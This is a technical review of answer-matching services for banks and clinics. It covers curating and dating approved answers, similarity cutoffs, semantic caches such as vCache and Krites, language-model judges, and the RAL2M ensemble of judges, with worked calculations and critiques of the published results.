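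Greedy selection is fast but doesn't always find the best subset. When Hong and colleagues chose 5 phrasings from 20, the greedy method reached a total distance of 5.15, compared with 4.37 for a random choice and 5.78 for the best subset. Finding the best subset required trying all 15,504 combinations, which took more than six and a half hours, while the greedy method took under two and a half minutes.

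The paper also claims that the greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. That guarantee requires diminishing returns, where a phrasing adds less as the subset grows. Here the opposite happens, since C adds 0.6 to a subset that contains only A, but 1.1 once D is included. *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) proves a weaker guarantee that suits this problem. A greedy method reaches at least half of the best total, as long as the budget is a number of items and the distance between two items is never greater than the total distance through a third. The proof does not cover a budget based on the length of each phrasing.

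Selecting the phrasings at the greatest distance from the others favours odd ones. The most distant phrasing may be useful slang, or it may ask a different question. Staff should therefore remove bad phrasings before the software selects from the rest. The experiment measured only variety, so it doesn't show how many more customers' questions the store would match.

### Dating and retiring entries

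The system sends approved answers word for word, so a wrong or outdated answer misinforms everyone who receives it. If a bank raises its £2.50 withdrawal fee and nobody edits the store, every customer who asks about the fee will read the old figure. The judge is unlikely to catch this, because it checks whether the answer fits the question, and the old answer still fits. But staff can correct the mistake for all future customers with one edit.

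Jennifer's volunteers found they could not keep up with everything. Xiao and colleagues interviewed nine of them, who described three kinds of information that needed frequent updates. Statistics such as case counts changed fastest but were the easiest to automate, and the team eventually had software insert official figures into prepared answers. Public policy, such as mask rules, had no single source, so volunteers kept rereading government websites. One wanted a tool that would monitor those sites and report any change. Scientific knowledge was the hardest to keep current because new findings appeared in many places and it was often unclear whether they made an existing answer obsolete.

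A store can make this easier by recording who approved each answer, its source and its next review date. When a source changes, staff can look up every answer that depends on it. The software can also stop sending an answer whose review date has passed and use the fallback instead. This trades some coverage for safety, so it makes more sense for a drug dose than for a branch's opening hours.

### Learning from declined questions

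Questions that end in the fallback are a source of new entries. Jennifer's administrators regularly exported the unanswered ones and assigned them to curators. Many organisations lose this information. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a company chatbot that can't answer a question about parental leave for adoption. The personnel department answers by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the same thing. CHAP, a proposed set of rules for how people and AI agents work together, would have the bot ask the expert directly and save the reply for next time.

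CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery, shows how a store can improve by adding answers that experts have checked. It writes its replies from a store that hospital staff curate, so it is not a matching service. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 weeks of its use at an eye hospital in Bangalore, where 318 patients and companions sent 1,992 messages. The bot replied within seconds and marked each reply as unverified. A doctor, or a coordinator for practical questions, then said whether the reply was "accurate and complete" and corrected it if not. A senior surgeon decided which of the checked answers to add to the store.

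In the first four weeks, the experts marked 65.6% of the bot's replies as accurate and complete. In the last four weeks they marked 84.6%, an improvement of about one percentage point a week. By then the surgeon had approved 205 additions, about eight or nine a week. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from easier questions or more lenient marking. But the bot also replied "I don't know" less often, as one would expect from a larger store.

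The surgeon reviewed the 290 answers that reached this stage, rejected 85, and edited about half of the rest, often to add information or to replace details such as dates and staff names that applied to only one patient. If the hospital had saved every expert's reply automatically, all 290 would have gone into the store unchanged.

Some contradictions still got into the store. The bot told one person that they could wash their hair 10 days after surgery, and a doctor confirmed it. Another doctor corrected the same advice to two weeks, and the surgeon added that answer to the store too. The bot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days" to different people, and doctors kept correcting it to suit their preferences. A matching service with both answers in its store would send whichever one the search returned. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the existing answers to similar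 questions, and keeping separate sections of the store for doctors who disagree.

Adding entries to the store can't resolve every question the system declines. Gaps in the store caused 37.5% of CataractBot's "I don't know" replies, but another 29.4% came from questions about a particular patient, such as what blood sugar level they should maintain before surgery. No general answer would have helped, and the experts had less reason to reply because they couldn't reuse what they wrote. They left about 1% of medical questions unverified, compared with about a quarter of practical ones, many of which were about an individual's schedule.

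Some places also lack a qualified expert to write missing answers. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a chatbot for health workers that sends unanswered questions to several local experts who are not doctors, then uses a language model to combine their replies into one. In a matching service, a qualified person would have to approve the combined answer before it entered the store.

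A log of declined questions also leaves out gaps where the judge accepted a wrong answer. If a customer asks about credit cards and receives the debit card answer, the question isn't logged, and staff don't learn that the credit card answer is missing. To find these gaps, staff also have to read a sample of the accepted matches.

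## Finding a candidate answer and having a model judge it

A bank's store can hold more than 100,000 phrasings, too many for a language model to read each time a customer writes. A fast search therefore finds a candidate answer, and the model judges only that one. Much of the evidence on both steps comes from semantic caches, which save a language model's replies and send them again when someone asks a similar question. Like a matching service, a semantic cache has to determine whether an existing answer fits a new question, but nobody has approved most of its answers.

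### How the search compares questions

The search usually compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent sentences. The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ × ‖x‖)

Here q is the embedding of the user's question and x is the embedding of a stored question. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

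Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks, "What will you charge me for taking out cash in Norway with my credit card?" and its embedding is (4, 3, 0), which has length 5. The stored embeddings here also have length 5.

| Stored question | Embedding | q · x | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does it cost to withdraw cash abroad with a debit card?" | (3, 4, 0) | 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
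| "Which credit card charges apply outside the UK?" | (4, 0, 3) | 16 + 0 + 0 = 16 | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| "When does my branch open?" | (0, 3, 4) | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 | 9/25 = 0.36 |

The search returns the debit card pair, although the right answer is also in the store. The numbers are invented, but real embedding models make the same kind of mistake.

The service computes the stored embeddings in advance. For a new question, it runs the embedding model once and then only compares numbers, which is fast even with a large store. But the model encodes each question separately, so it can't give extra weight to "credit" in the new question when the stored question has "debit" in the same place.

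A cross-encoder reads both texts together and returns a single score, so it can pick up such differences. But it has to run separately for every pair, so developers use it only on a shortlist. The system in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), which handles questions about banks' financial statements, fetches 100 passages by embedding, then uses a cross-encoder to choose the best ones. A language model acting as judge also reads the texts together, and it can follow written instructions about what counts as a match.

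### Why one cutoff fails

The simplest rule accepts a candidate if its similarity score exceeds a fixed cutoff. This works only if candidates that fit score higher than those that don't. An article in the trade publication InfoQ describes tests of seven embedding models on 1,000 real banking queries. A customer who wrote "I don't want this card anymore" got instructions for closing an investment account, a match that scored 88.7%. Someone looking for a cash machine got instructions for checking a loan balance, which scored 80.9%. At a common cutoff of 0.7, the false positive rate reached 99% for some models.

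Good matches can also score low. For example, "What's the word on my dog having honey?" and "Can my dog have honey?" can fall below a cautious cutoff (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*).

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no similarity cutoff can reliably separate the questions a stored answer fits from those it doesn't. Suppose the answer fits question q⁺ but not question q⁻, and q⁻ scores at least as high as q⁺. Every cutoff that accepts q⁺ then also accepts q⁻. Such pairs are common because adding one condition to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding. Similarity also doesn't measure whether the stored answer is correct. If that answer names the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps, a user who asks the exact stored question will get the wrong answer despite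 a perfect similarity score.

A very high cutoff reduces the errors but leaves many more questions unanswered. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) tested three cutoffs on five sets of questions, including chatbot prompts and web searches.

| Cutoff | Chatbot prompts answered from the cache | Web searches answered from the cache | Wrong answers in the worst run on any set, as a share of all questions |
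|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% |

A cutoff that suits one embedding model may be useless with another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a cutoff of 0.55 with the small model MiniLM. With gte-base, two random questions score above 0.55 on average, so almost everything would have counted as a match. The equivalent cutoff for gte-base was 0.85. A bank that upgrades its embedding model without resetting the cutoff could start sending wrong answers to most of its customers.

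The usual test for choosing a model can also mislead developers. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* that it measures only how well a model ranks right matches above wrong ones, so a model can do well on it and still have no fixed cutoff that works in practice. More training data did not solve this problem, but changing the training objective helped, as did rescaling each score against the other candidates' scores.

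### vCache's rule for each stored question

vCache, a semantic cache that Schroeder and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the single cutoff with a separate rule for each stored question. Its benchmarks showed that the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, and that the best cutoff varies widely from one stored question to another. An operator sets an error limit, δ, such as 1% of all questions, and vCache learns from experience how far it can trust each entry.

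It learns whenever it asks the language model for a new reply instead of reusing the stored one. If the two replies agree, vCache records that the stored reply would have been right at that similarity score, s. It then fits a curve to the entry's records:

P(right | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − θ)))

θ is the score at which the stored reply is right half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. With few records the curve is uncertain, so vCache uses a pessimistic estimate, α, of the chance that the stored reply is right. It asks the language model with probability

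τ = 1 − δ/(1 − α)

and otherwise sends the stored reply. Suppose δ is 1% and α is 95%. Then τ is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8, so vCache sends the stored reply only 20% of the time. The chance of a wrong answer is at most 20% × 5% = 1%, which is the limit. Once α reaches 99%, τ falls to zero and vCache always sends the stored reply.

The guarantee assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the mix of questions stays the same. Cui and colleagues tested vCache at three limits on each of their five sets, and it stayed within the limit in 14 of the 15 cases. It was also very cautious, with errors at only 12–55% of what the limit allowed on the three sets in random order. vCache won't reuse an entry with fewer than four records, and 33–64% of decisions involved such an entry.

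The limit also covers only disagreement with the language model, which may be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache for tasks on which the model's accuracy was between 8% and 38%. Measured against the correct answers, 62–92% of the replies that vCache reused were wrong. A bank with approved answers would need staff or a judge to say whether each match was right, rather than checking the answers against a model's free-form replies.

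Cui and colleagues' own cache, Surplus, pools the evidence from different phrasings of a question and stayed within the limit in all 15 cases. For a random 20% of the questions it would have answered from the cache, Surplus instead asks the language model and checks whether the cached answer would have been wrong. For each error found this way, about four others reach users, because four times as many questions go unchecked. A matching service could similarly estimate its false acceptances by having staff check a random sample of accepted matches.

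Any such estimate depends on how answers are judged. With a 1% limit and the benchmark's own labels, vCache reused answers for 16.4% of chatbot prompts. That share was about 6.7% with a small language model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge, and 3.0% with the larger and stricter Qwen3.8-27B. On web searches, human reviewers were also stricter than the benchmark's labels.

### What the judge reads and checks

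In Singh and colleagues' design, Krites, the judge receives the user's question, the stored question and the stored answer. It needs the stored question because an answer such as "£2.50 per withdrawal" doesn't identify the card. The stored answer, in turn, may contain conditions that the stored question leaves out, such as different processing times for paper and electronic certificates. A service could also show the judge a supporting passage, which might help when, for example, a customer uses a product's old name.

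Singh and colleagues' instructions tell the judge to compare intent and specific details, and to consider whether the answer must be current or personal. In a bank, these checks might work as follows:

| Check | User's question | Candidate | Why the judge should reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "How do I cancel my card?" | How to replace a card | The customer wants something else |
| Names | "What's the fee on my credit card?" | The debit card fee | It concerns a different product |
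| Amounts | "How do I send £30,000?" | How to make payments of up to £10,000 | The amount is over the limit |
| Dates | "What will the fee be next year?" | This year's fee | The fee may change |
| Personal data | "Why did you charge me £2.50 yesterday?" | The general fee | The reply requires the customer's records |

The last check matters even when the subject is exactly right. The general fee may explain the charge, but confirming this requires the account records.

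Ordinary software can do some of this work when the details are predictable. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a cache for questions about company data, in which wrong pairs often had similarity scores above 0.95. In a test of 200 questions, 146 should not have received a stored answer. All 146 passed the similarity cutoff, but a series of fixed checks then rejected them all, adding about 20 milliseconds. The cache correctly answered 47 of the other 54 questions, and the remaining seven scored below the cutoff. With zero errors in 146 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Fixed checks would also work less well on a patient's message, where the important detail could be almost anything.

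Developers can improve a judge by adding detailed rules or worked examples to its instructions, but the gains aren't reliable. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, describes a medical judge whose average scoring error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 to 0.94 with examples and to 0.62 with guidelines. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found no such pattern in German hospital texts. Six open-weight models looked for errors in letters to patients, and adding examples raised the share of errors found by 17 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 15 for another. A service therefore has to test its instructions on the model it will use, and retest them when that model changes.

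### A one-word verdict

Krites limits the judge's output to a single token, "approve" or "reject". Software can act on that directly, and the model takes less time to write one token than a paragraph. The probability the model assigns to "approve" can also serve as a score, so a service can require a higher score where a wrong answer would do more harm.

Singh and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. This reduces the chance that two customers with the same question get different verdicts. When Pakull and colleagues ran their judges with three random seeds, the pass-or-fail verdicts differed between seeds about 6–10% of the time, depending on the model.

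A model that gives a one-token verdict can't reason in writing first, but this may matter less than expected. In Pakull and colleagues' test, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering found 62% of the clinical errors, while a version that answers directly found 90% with the same instructions. However, the reasoning version raised fewer false alarms.

Without written reasons, staff also find it harder to see why a judge made a mistake. A service could have the judge explain a sample of its decisions later, when no user is waiting. However, a model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision.

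### Krites: judging in the background

Singh and colleagues at Apple designed Krites for a service with two collections of answers. One holds curated answers that people or a stronger model have checked in advance. The other is a temporary cache of replies that a language model wrote for earlier users. Krites is not an answer-matching service, because the model writes a new reply if neither collection has a match. But its curated collection works like a store of approved answers, and its judge also decides whether a candidate answer fits the question.

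Krites handles a question according to its similarity to the closest curated question:

- **Above the cutoff**, it sends the curated answer without consulting the judge.
- **In an uncertain band just below the cutoff**, it sends a reply from the temporary cache or has the model write one. The judge then considers the curated answer in the background.
- **Below the band**, it replies in the same way but doesn't consult the judge.

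If the judge approves, Krites saves the curated answer in the temporary cache under the user's wording. The first person to ask about a dog "having honey" gets a model-written reply, but the next person to word the question that way gets the curated answer, unless the cache has deleted it.

Singh and colleagues simulated this on about 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches. They used the first fifth of each set to choose the curated questions and treated the rest as incoming traffic.

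| | Curated answers served with a cutoff alone | Curated answers served with Krites |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Web searches | 2.2% | 8.6% |

These gains come from a simulation with a perfect judge. It approved a match whenever the benchmark's labels marked the two questions as equivalent, without running a language model. It also set the bottom of the uncertain band at zero, so the judge could consider almost any candidate below the cutoff. A service with a narrower band would need fewer judgements but recover fewer curated answers.

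The number of extra curated replies each judgement produces also depends on how often questions recur. If the judge approves a fifth of the pairs it considers, and later users ask each approved question five times, one judgement produces one extra curated reply on average. Judging a rare question takes as much computation but produces almost no extra curated replies.

Singh and colleagues tested a real judge by giving 100 pairs from the uncertain band to Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed with people on 99 of them. That is encouraging, but with only 100 pairs, the true disagreement rate could still be about 5%. The test also doesn't show how often the judge approves a bad match. If people had rejected only 20 of the pairs, a single wrong approval would mean the judge had approved 5% of the bad ones.

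The paper gives a simple bound on the harm from such mistakes:

added error ≤ ε × p

where ε is the judge's false-approve rate and p is the share of traffic that receives answers through the judge's approvals. In the simulation, p was 19.4% − 8.2% = 11.2% of chatbot prompts. With an ε of 1%, wrong approvals would add errors on at most 0.11% of prompts, or about one in 900.

This bound is too low if ε is a share of all the pairs judged, which is how Singh and colleagues define it. Suppose the judge considers 1,000 pairs, rightly approves 190 and wrongly approves 10. The wrong approvals are 1% of the pairs but 5% of the approvals. If users ask all the approved questions equally often, the added error is 5% × 11.2%, or 0.56% of prompts. For the bound to hold, ε must be the share of wrong answers among those that users receive through approvals.

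The bound also leaves out errors that occur after a correct approval. Krites sends the saved answer to anyone whose question is similar enough to the approved wording, without having the judge check the new question. In Cui and colleagues' tests, a version of Krites with perfect verdicts exceeded the error limit in 9 of 15 cases, by up to 2.9 times. Since the judge made no mistakes, the errors must have come from the similarity cutoffs.

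### Judging before or after the reply

A service can instead make the user wait while the model judges the candidate answer. Singh and colleagues decided against this because it adds a model call to many requests, and people use a semantic cache mainly to save time and money.

| | Judge every candidate before replying | Judge in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each user waits for the verdict | None |
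| First user with an unusual wording | Gets the approved answer if the judge accepts it | Gets the fallback or a model-written reply |
| Wrong match with a high score | The judge can stop it | The user receives it |
| Bad match that the judge approves | The user receives it | Later users receive it |

For a bank or a clinic, it is much safer to judge a match before sending the answer. In the InfoQ examples, some of the worst matches have high scores, and a background judge like the one in Krites never checks those. The delay is also easier to accept in a matching service than in a RAG system, because the model writes only one token instead of a whole reply.

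Background judging is more useful for expanding the store. Each match the judge approves is in effect a new phrasing, in a real customer's words, of a question the store already answers. No customer is waiting at that point, so staff can check the phrasing before the service uses it.

### Where judges and clinicians disagree

The best recent evidence on how well judge models perform in medicine is indirect because it concerns text that a model wrote. A matching judge instead decides whether an answer that clinicians have already approved suits a new question.

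In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic and an assistant that answers from approved educational material. Two physicians assessed each exchange and settled any disagreements with a third. They considered 357 of the replies wrong, and the judge passed 35 of those (9.8%). It rejected 50 of the other 928 (5.4%). If the judge had filtered the replies before patients saw them, the share of wrong replies would have fallen from 28% to 4%.

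A matching judge might not do as well. Some of the wrong replies failed to answer the question, which is easier to spot than an answer that looks right but isn't. The judge and the assistant also used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and shared some source material, so they may have been prone to some of the same errors.

The judge's false alarms may be a bigger problem for stored answers. Of the 50 correct replies it rejected, it marked half as incomplete or not specific enough, for example about timing. Stored answers have to be general because many people will receive them, so a judge this strict would probably reject many that clinicians would consider good enough.

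Pakull and colleagues' results were less favourable. Their best judge missed 10% of the major and critical errors that clinicians had marked in patient letters, and it also raised many false alarms. The worst missed 87%. The judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, so the findings are most relevant to hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company. They may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

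Model judges are especially poor at detecting what an answer leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could separate complete medical replies from incomplete ones. The judges' area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that a judge rates a random complete reply above a random incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the replies.

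Even when a model judge and a clinician agreed that a reply was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one example, both marked down advice on exercise in pregnancy. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model's was that it lacked information about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The strongest model in this study was GPT-5 mini, and newer ones may do better. The problem matters for matching because an answer that fully covers the stored question can be dangerously incomplete for a patient who mentions another medicine.

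Doctors also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can score. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior eye specialist, a trainee and a model rated answers to patients' questions about their eyes. On accuracy, the model agreed with the specialist 89.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the trainee. On completeness, the trainee agreed with the specialist more often (79.5%) than the model did (73.3%).

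Judges can also miss an entire kind of failure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) compared a panel of three model judges with two physicians on 95 simulated emergency consultations. The panel agreed almost perfectly with both physicians about when the AI doctor had given in to a patient's demands. But one physician also labeled 5.3% of the conversations "avoidance" and the other labeled 10.5%, while the panel's majority vote never used that label. A matching service needs to catch a similar failure, where an approved answer is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. Adding more judges won't help if they all overlook it.

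## Combining several judges: the RAL2M experiments

Having several models judge each match can catch errors that one model would miss, but only if the models make different mistakes. RAL2M, published by Hong and colleagues in January 2026, tested this idea on answer matching, while most research on panels of judges covers other tasks. A majority vote of five small models accepted 49.2% of the candidates that didn't fit. A method trained to weigh the same five votes accepted 13.9%. The main test used simulated questions on mostly general topics, so it is indirect evidence of how well the method would work for a bank or a clinic.

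### The task and the test questions

Hong and colleagues define the task as estimating

p(y = 1 | q, R, qᵢ, aᵢ)

Here q is the user's question, (qᵢ, aᵢ) is the stored pair that the search returned, and R is a set of supporting passages. y is 1 if the pair fits the question and 0 if it doesn't. These experiments used a threshold of 0.5 for sending the answer.

The researchers took 10,020 question-answer pairs from five public collections, along with 47,975 passages. They used a language model to write new questions for each pair. Half were rewordings of the stored question, and half were different questions on the same topic. Two models checked the questions and five people cleaned the results, which left 82,606. They used 70% for training and 30% for testing.

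| Stored question | Rewording that fits | Near miss that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Who invented the first synthetic polymer?" | "Who first engineered a polymer that was fully synthetic?" | "What scientist is credited with making the very first synthetic material?" |
| "What is the average annual salary of a dancer?" | "On average, how much do dancers make in a year?" | "What would you pay a typical professional dancer yearly?" |

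Some near misses leave out a detail instead of changing one. For example, one asks for the name of "this English chef's sister" without saying which chef. The right response to every near miss is the fallback.

Four of the collections cover general knowledge and one covers COVID-19. All five come from *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a larger benchmark for testing retrieval-augmented generation. RAGBench also has collections on finance, legal contracts and customer support, which are closer to the services RAL2M is meant for, but Hong and colleagues didn't use them.

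### Why a majority vote may add little

If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

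Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, which is closer to matching than most judging tasks are. In the main test φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

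Choosing models from different companies did not prevent the judges from making similar errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked panels of models which of two replies was better. One panel had five small models much like those in RAL2M, and another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three large models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, compared with 2.8 for the five small ones. But the large models' majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the small ones. A service that can use a much more accurate judge should probably do so before trying to make its judges more independent.

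### How RAL2M weighs the votes

The five judges in RAL2M are Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, all small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Each reads the user's question and the stored pair, then answers "Yes" or "No". A much smaller model, which Hong and colleagues call a query-adaptive latent ensemble, then combines the five votes. Its only inputs are the votes and the embedding of the user's question, so it can't check the stored answer. It learns from labeled examples which judges are reliable on which kinds of question.

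The ensemble gives each judge i a hidden competence score, zᵢ, which depends on three things:

- **The question.** A neural network reads the question's embedding, e, and predicts each judge's score. The prediction has a mean, μᵢ(e), and a variance, σᵢ², which is larger when the network is less sure.
- **The vote.** The judge's vote, sᵢ, is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and it moves the score up or down.
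- **The consensus.** Another network gives each judge a weight between 0 and 1, called a gate, gᵢ. A further network, f, combines the weighted scores into one consensus score, c = f(g₁z₁, …, g₅z₅). A positive c points towards rejection.

An energy function joins the three parts. Its value is low when the expected competence, the votes and the verdict are consistent with one another:

E(y, z) = Φ(z; e) + Λ(s, z) + Ψ(y, z; e)

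Φ covers the question, Λ the votes and Ψ the consensus. In detail, Λ is the sum of θᵢzᵢ + Wᵢsᵢzᵢ over the judges, where θᵢ and Wᵢ are learned numbers. Ψ is λ_y × c, where λ₀ is negative and λ₁ is positive, so a positive c lowers the energy of rejecting (y = 0) and raises the energy of accepting (y = 1). The model turns energy into probability with

P(y, z | s, e) = exp(−E) / C

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

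Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the scores can take infinitely many values. The software therefore starts from the predicted scores and updates them repeatedly:

new μᵢ = (μᵢ(e)/σᵢ² + θᵢ + Wᵢsᵢ + gᵢλ̄) / (1/σᵢ² + 1)

λ̄ is the average of λ₀ and λ₁, weighted by how likely each verdict currently looks. The software blends each new value with the previous one to keep the scores from swinging back and forth. After 60 rounds it draws 1,024 random sets of scores around the final values, calculates the probability of a match for each set, and takes the average.

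### A minority that wins the vote

Suppose a customer asks about the fee on a credit card and the search returns the pair about debit cards. Judges A and B, which tend to make the same mistakes about types of card, accept it. Judge C rejects it, and in training C was usually right on questions like this one.

The competence scores and gates below come from an example by Hong and colleagues. They leave out the step in which the votes change the scores, so this version adds one round of that step, using the invented settings σᵢ² = 1, θᵢ = 1, Wᵢ = −2 and λ̄ = 0.

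| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Expected competence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score after the vote | (0.2 + 1 − 2)/2 = −0.40 | (0.3 + 1 − 2)/2 = −0.35 | (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 |
| Gate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score × gate | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.86 |

If f adds up the last row, c is 0.60. With a multiplier of 3, the probability that the pair fits is 1 / (1 + exp(3 × 0.60)), or about 14%, so the service declines. Under a majority vote, the service would have sent the debit card fee. If C had also accepted, c would have been about −0.31 and the probability 71%, so the service would have sent the answer.

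In real panels, judges that make similar errors do sometimes outvote the rest. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the majority of ten judges was wrong on 319 items. Removing one such group of judges made the majority right on 104 of them.

### Results on the simulated questions

Hong and colleagues report accuracy, false acceptance, precision and F1. Precision, P, is the share of accepted candidates that fit. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of fitting candidates that the system accepts. They don't report recall for this test, but it follows from the other two:

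recall = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

For the full method, that is 0.634 × 0.730 / (1.460 − 0.634), or 56%.

| Method | Accuracy | False acceptance | Recall (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cutoff of 0.85 | 53.1% | 38.3% | 42% |
| Single small model, on average | 55.5% | 50.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 61.3% | 78% |
| Debate | 59.7% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Majority vote | 60.2% | 49.2% | 73% |
| Weighted vote | 59.6% | 41.1% | 61% |
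| Simpler neural ensemble | 64.2% | 32.5% | 60% |
| Full RAL2M method | 70.7% | 13.9% | 56% |

The full method's recall may be lower than the table shows. Its accuracy and false acceptance rate imply a recall of about 50%, rather than the reported 56%. For the other methods in the table, the implied and reported recall agree to within about a percentage point.

The same arithmetic shows that about 57% of the candidates in the test did not fit. A service that declined every question would therefore have scored about 57% with no false acceptances. The similarity cutoff, GPT-5 and the average small model all scored lower, and the majority vote scored only about three points higher.

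The full method is clearly better, but it still makes too many mistakes for a bank or a clinic. Out of 1,000 test questions, it would send roughly 215 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 27% of the answers sent would be wrong. GPT-5 would send about 340 right answers and 350 wrong ones. Half the test questions were deliberate near misses, so both would probably do better in a real service.

The judges' low individual accuracy explains the majority vote's poor result better than correlated errors do. Five independent judges that were each right 55.5% of the time would reach 60.2% by majority vote, the same as the actual vote. The best single model, Qwen, scored higher than the vote, at 63.9% without the supporting passages. The passages raised the other four models' accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points but lowered Qwen's to 61.1%.

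Mistral may have contributed almost nothing. It scored about 43%, the same as a judge that accepts everything. Its verdicts were nearly uncorrelated with the other models', which would also happen if it almost always answered "Yes". Hong and colleagues instead treat the low correlation as evidence of how much judges differ.

This also changes the meaning of another of their findings, that at least one of the five judges was right on 98.5% of the questions. They take it as a sign that combining the votes better could recover many more correct verdicts. But with only two possible verdicts, one judge must be right whenever two disagree, so a panel with one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would score 100% on this measure.

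The share of questions that at least one model gets right is more informative when there are several possible answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

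### Where the improvement comes from

RAL2M gained 10.5 points, but other attempts to improve on majority voting have gained much less. Kohli tried several ways of weighting judges, including by their measured accuracy. The best stable method recovered only 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested rules that give less weight to judges with similar errors, and found no improvement over a plain majority on eight sets of factual claims.

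One likely reason is that RAL2M changes the judges' weights from question to question, while Kohli's methods kept them fixed. RAL2M also had far more labeled data, about 58,000 training questions. When trained on a tenth of those, its accuracy was 56.5%, below that of the majority vote. With half, its accuracy was 67.6% and its false acceptance rate was 27.2%.

Hong and colleagues credit much of the gain to modelling how the judges depend on one another, because the full method beat a simpler ensemble that also adjusts its weights to the question. But they trained the two differently, giving extra weight to fitting candidates in the simpler ensemble to improve recall. That would also tend to raise false acceptance. A fairer comparison would set both methods to accept the same share of fitting candidates and then count how many wrong ones each accepts.

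Another possible explanation is that the ensemble learned to recognise how the near misses were written. Many are vaguer or broader than the stored question, and the training and test questions came from the same process. The ensemble's input includes the question's embedding, so it could learn to reject vague wording however the judges vote. Training a model on the embeddings alone, without the judges' votes, would show how much this matters. Hong and colleagues did not report such a test.

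They did test panels of different sizes, adding the models in a random order:

| Number of judges | Accuracy: majority vote | Accuracy: RAL2M | False acceptance: majority vote | False acceptance: RAL2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.6% | 65.8% | 42.0% | 28.9% |
| 3 | 48.4% | 66.2% | 87.2% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 69.1% | 41.8% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 49.2% | 13.9% |

With three judges, the majority vote accepted 87% of the wrong candidates, probably because two lenient judges outvoted a stricter one. RAL2M avoided this, and even with two judges it was more accurate than any majority vote.

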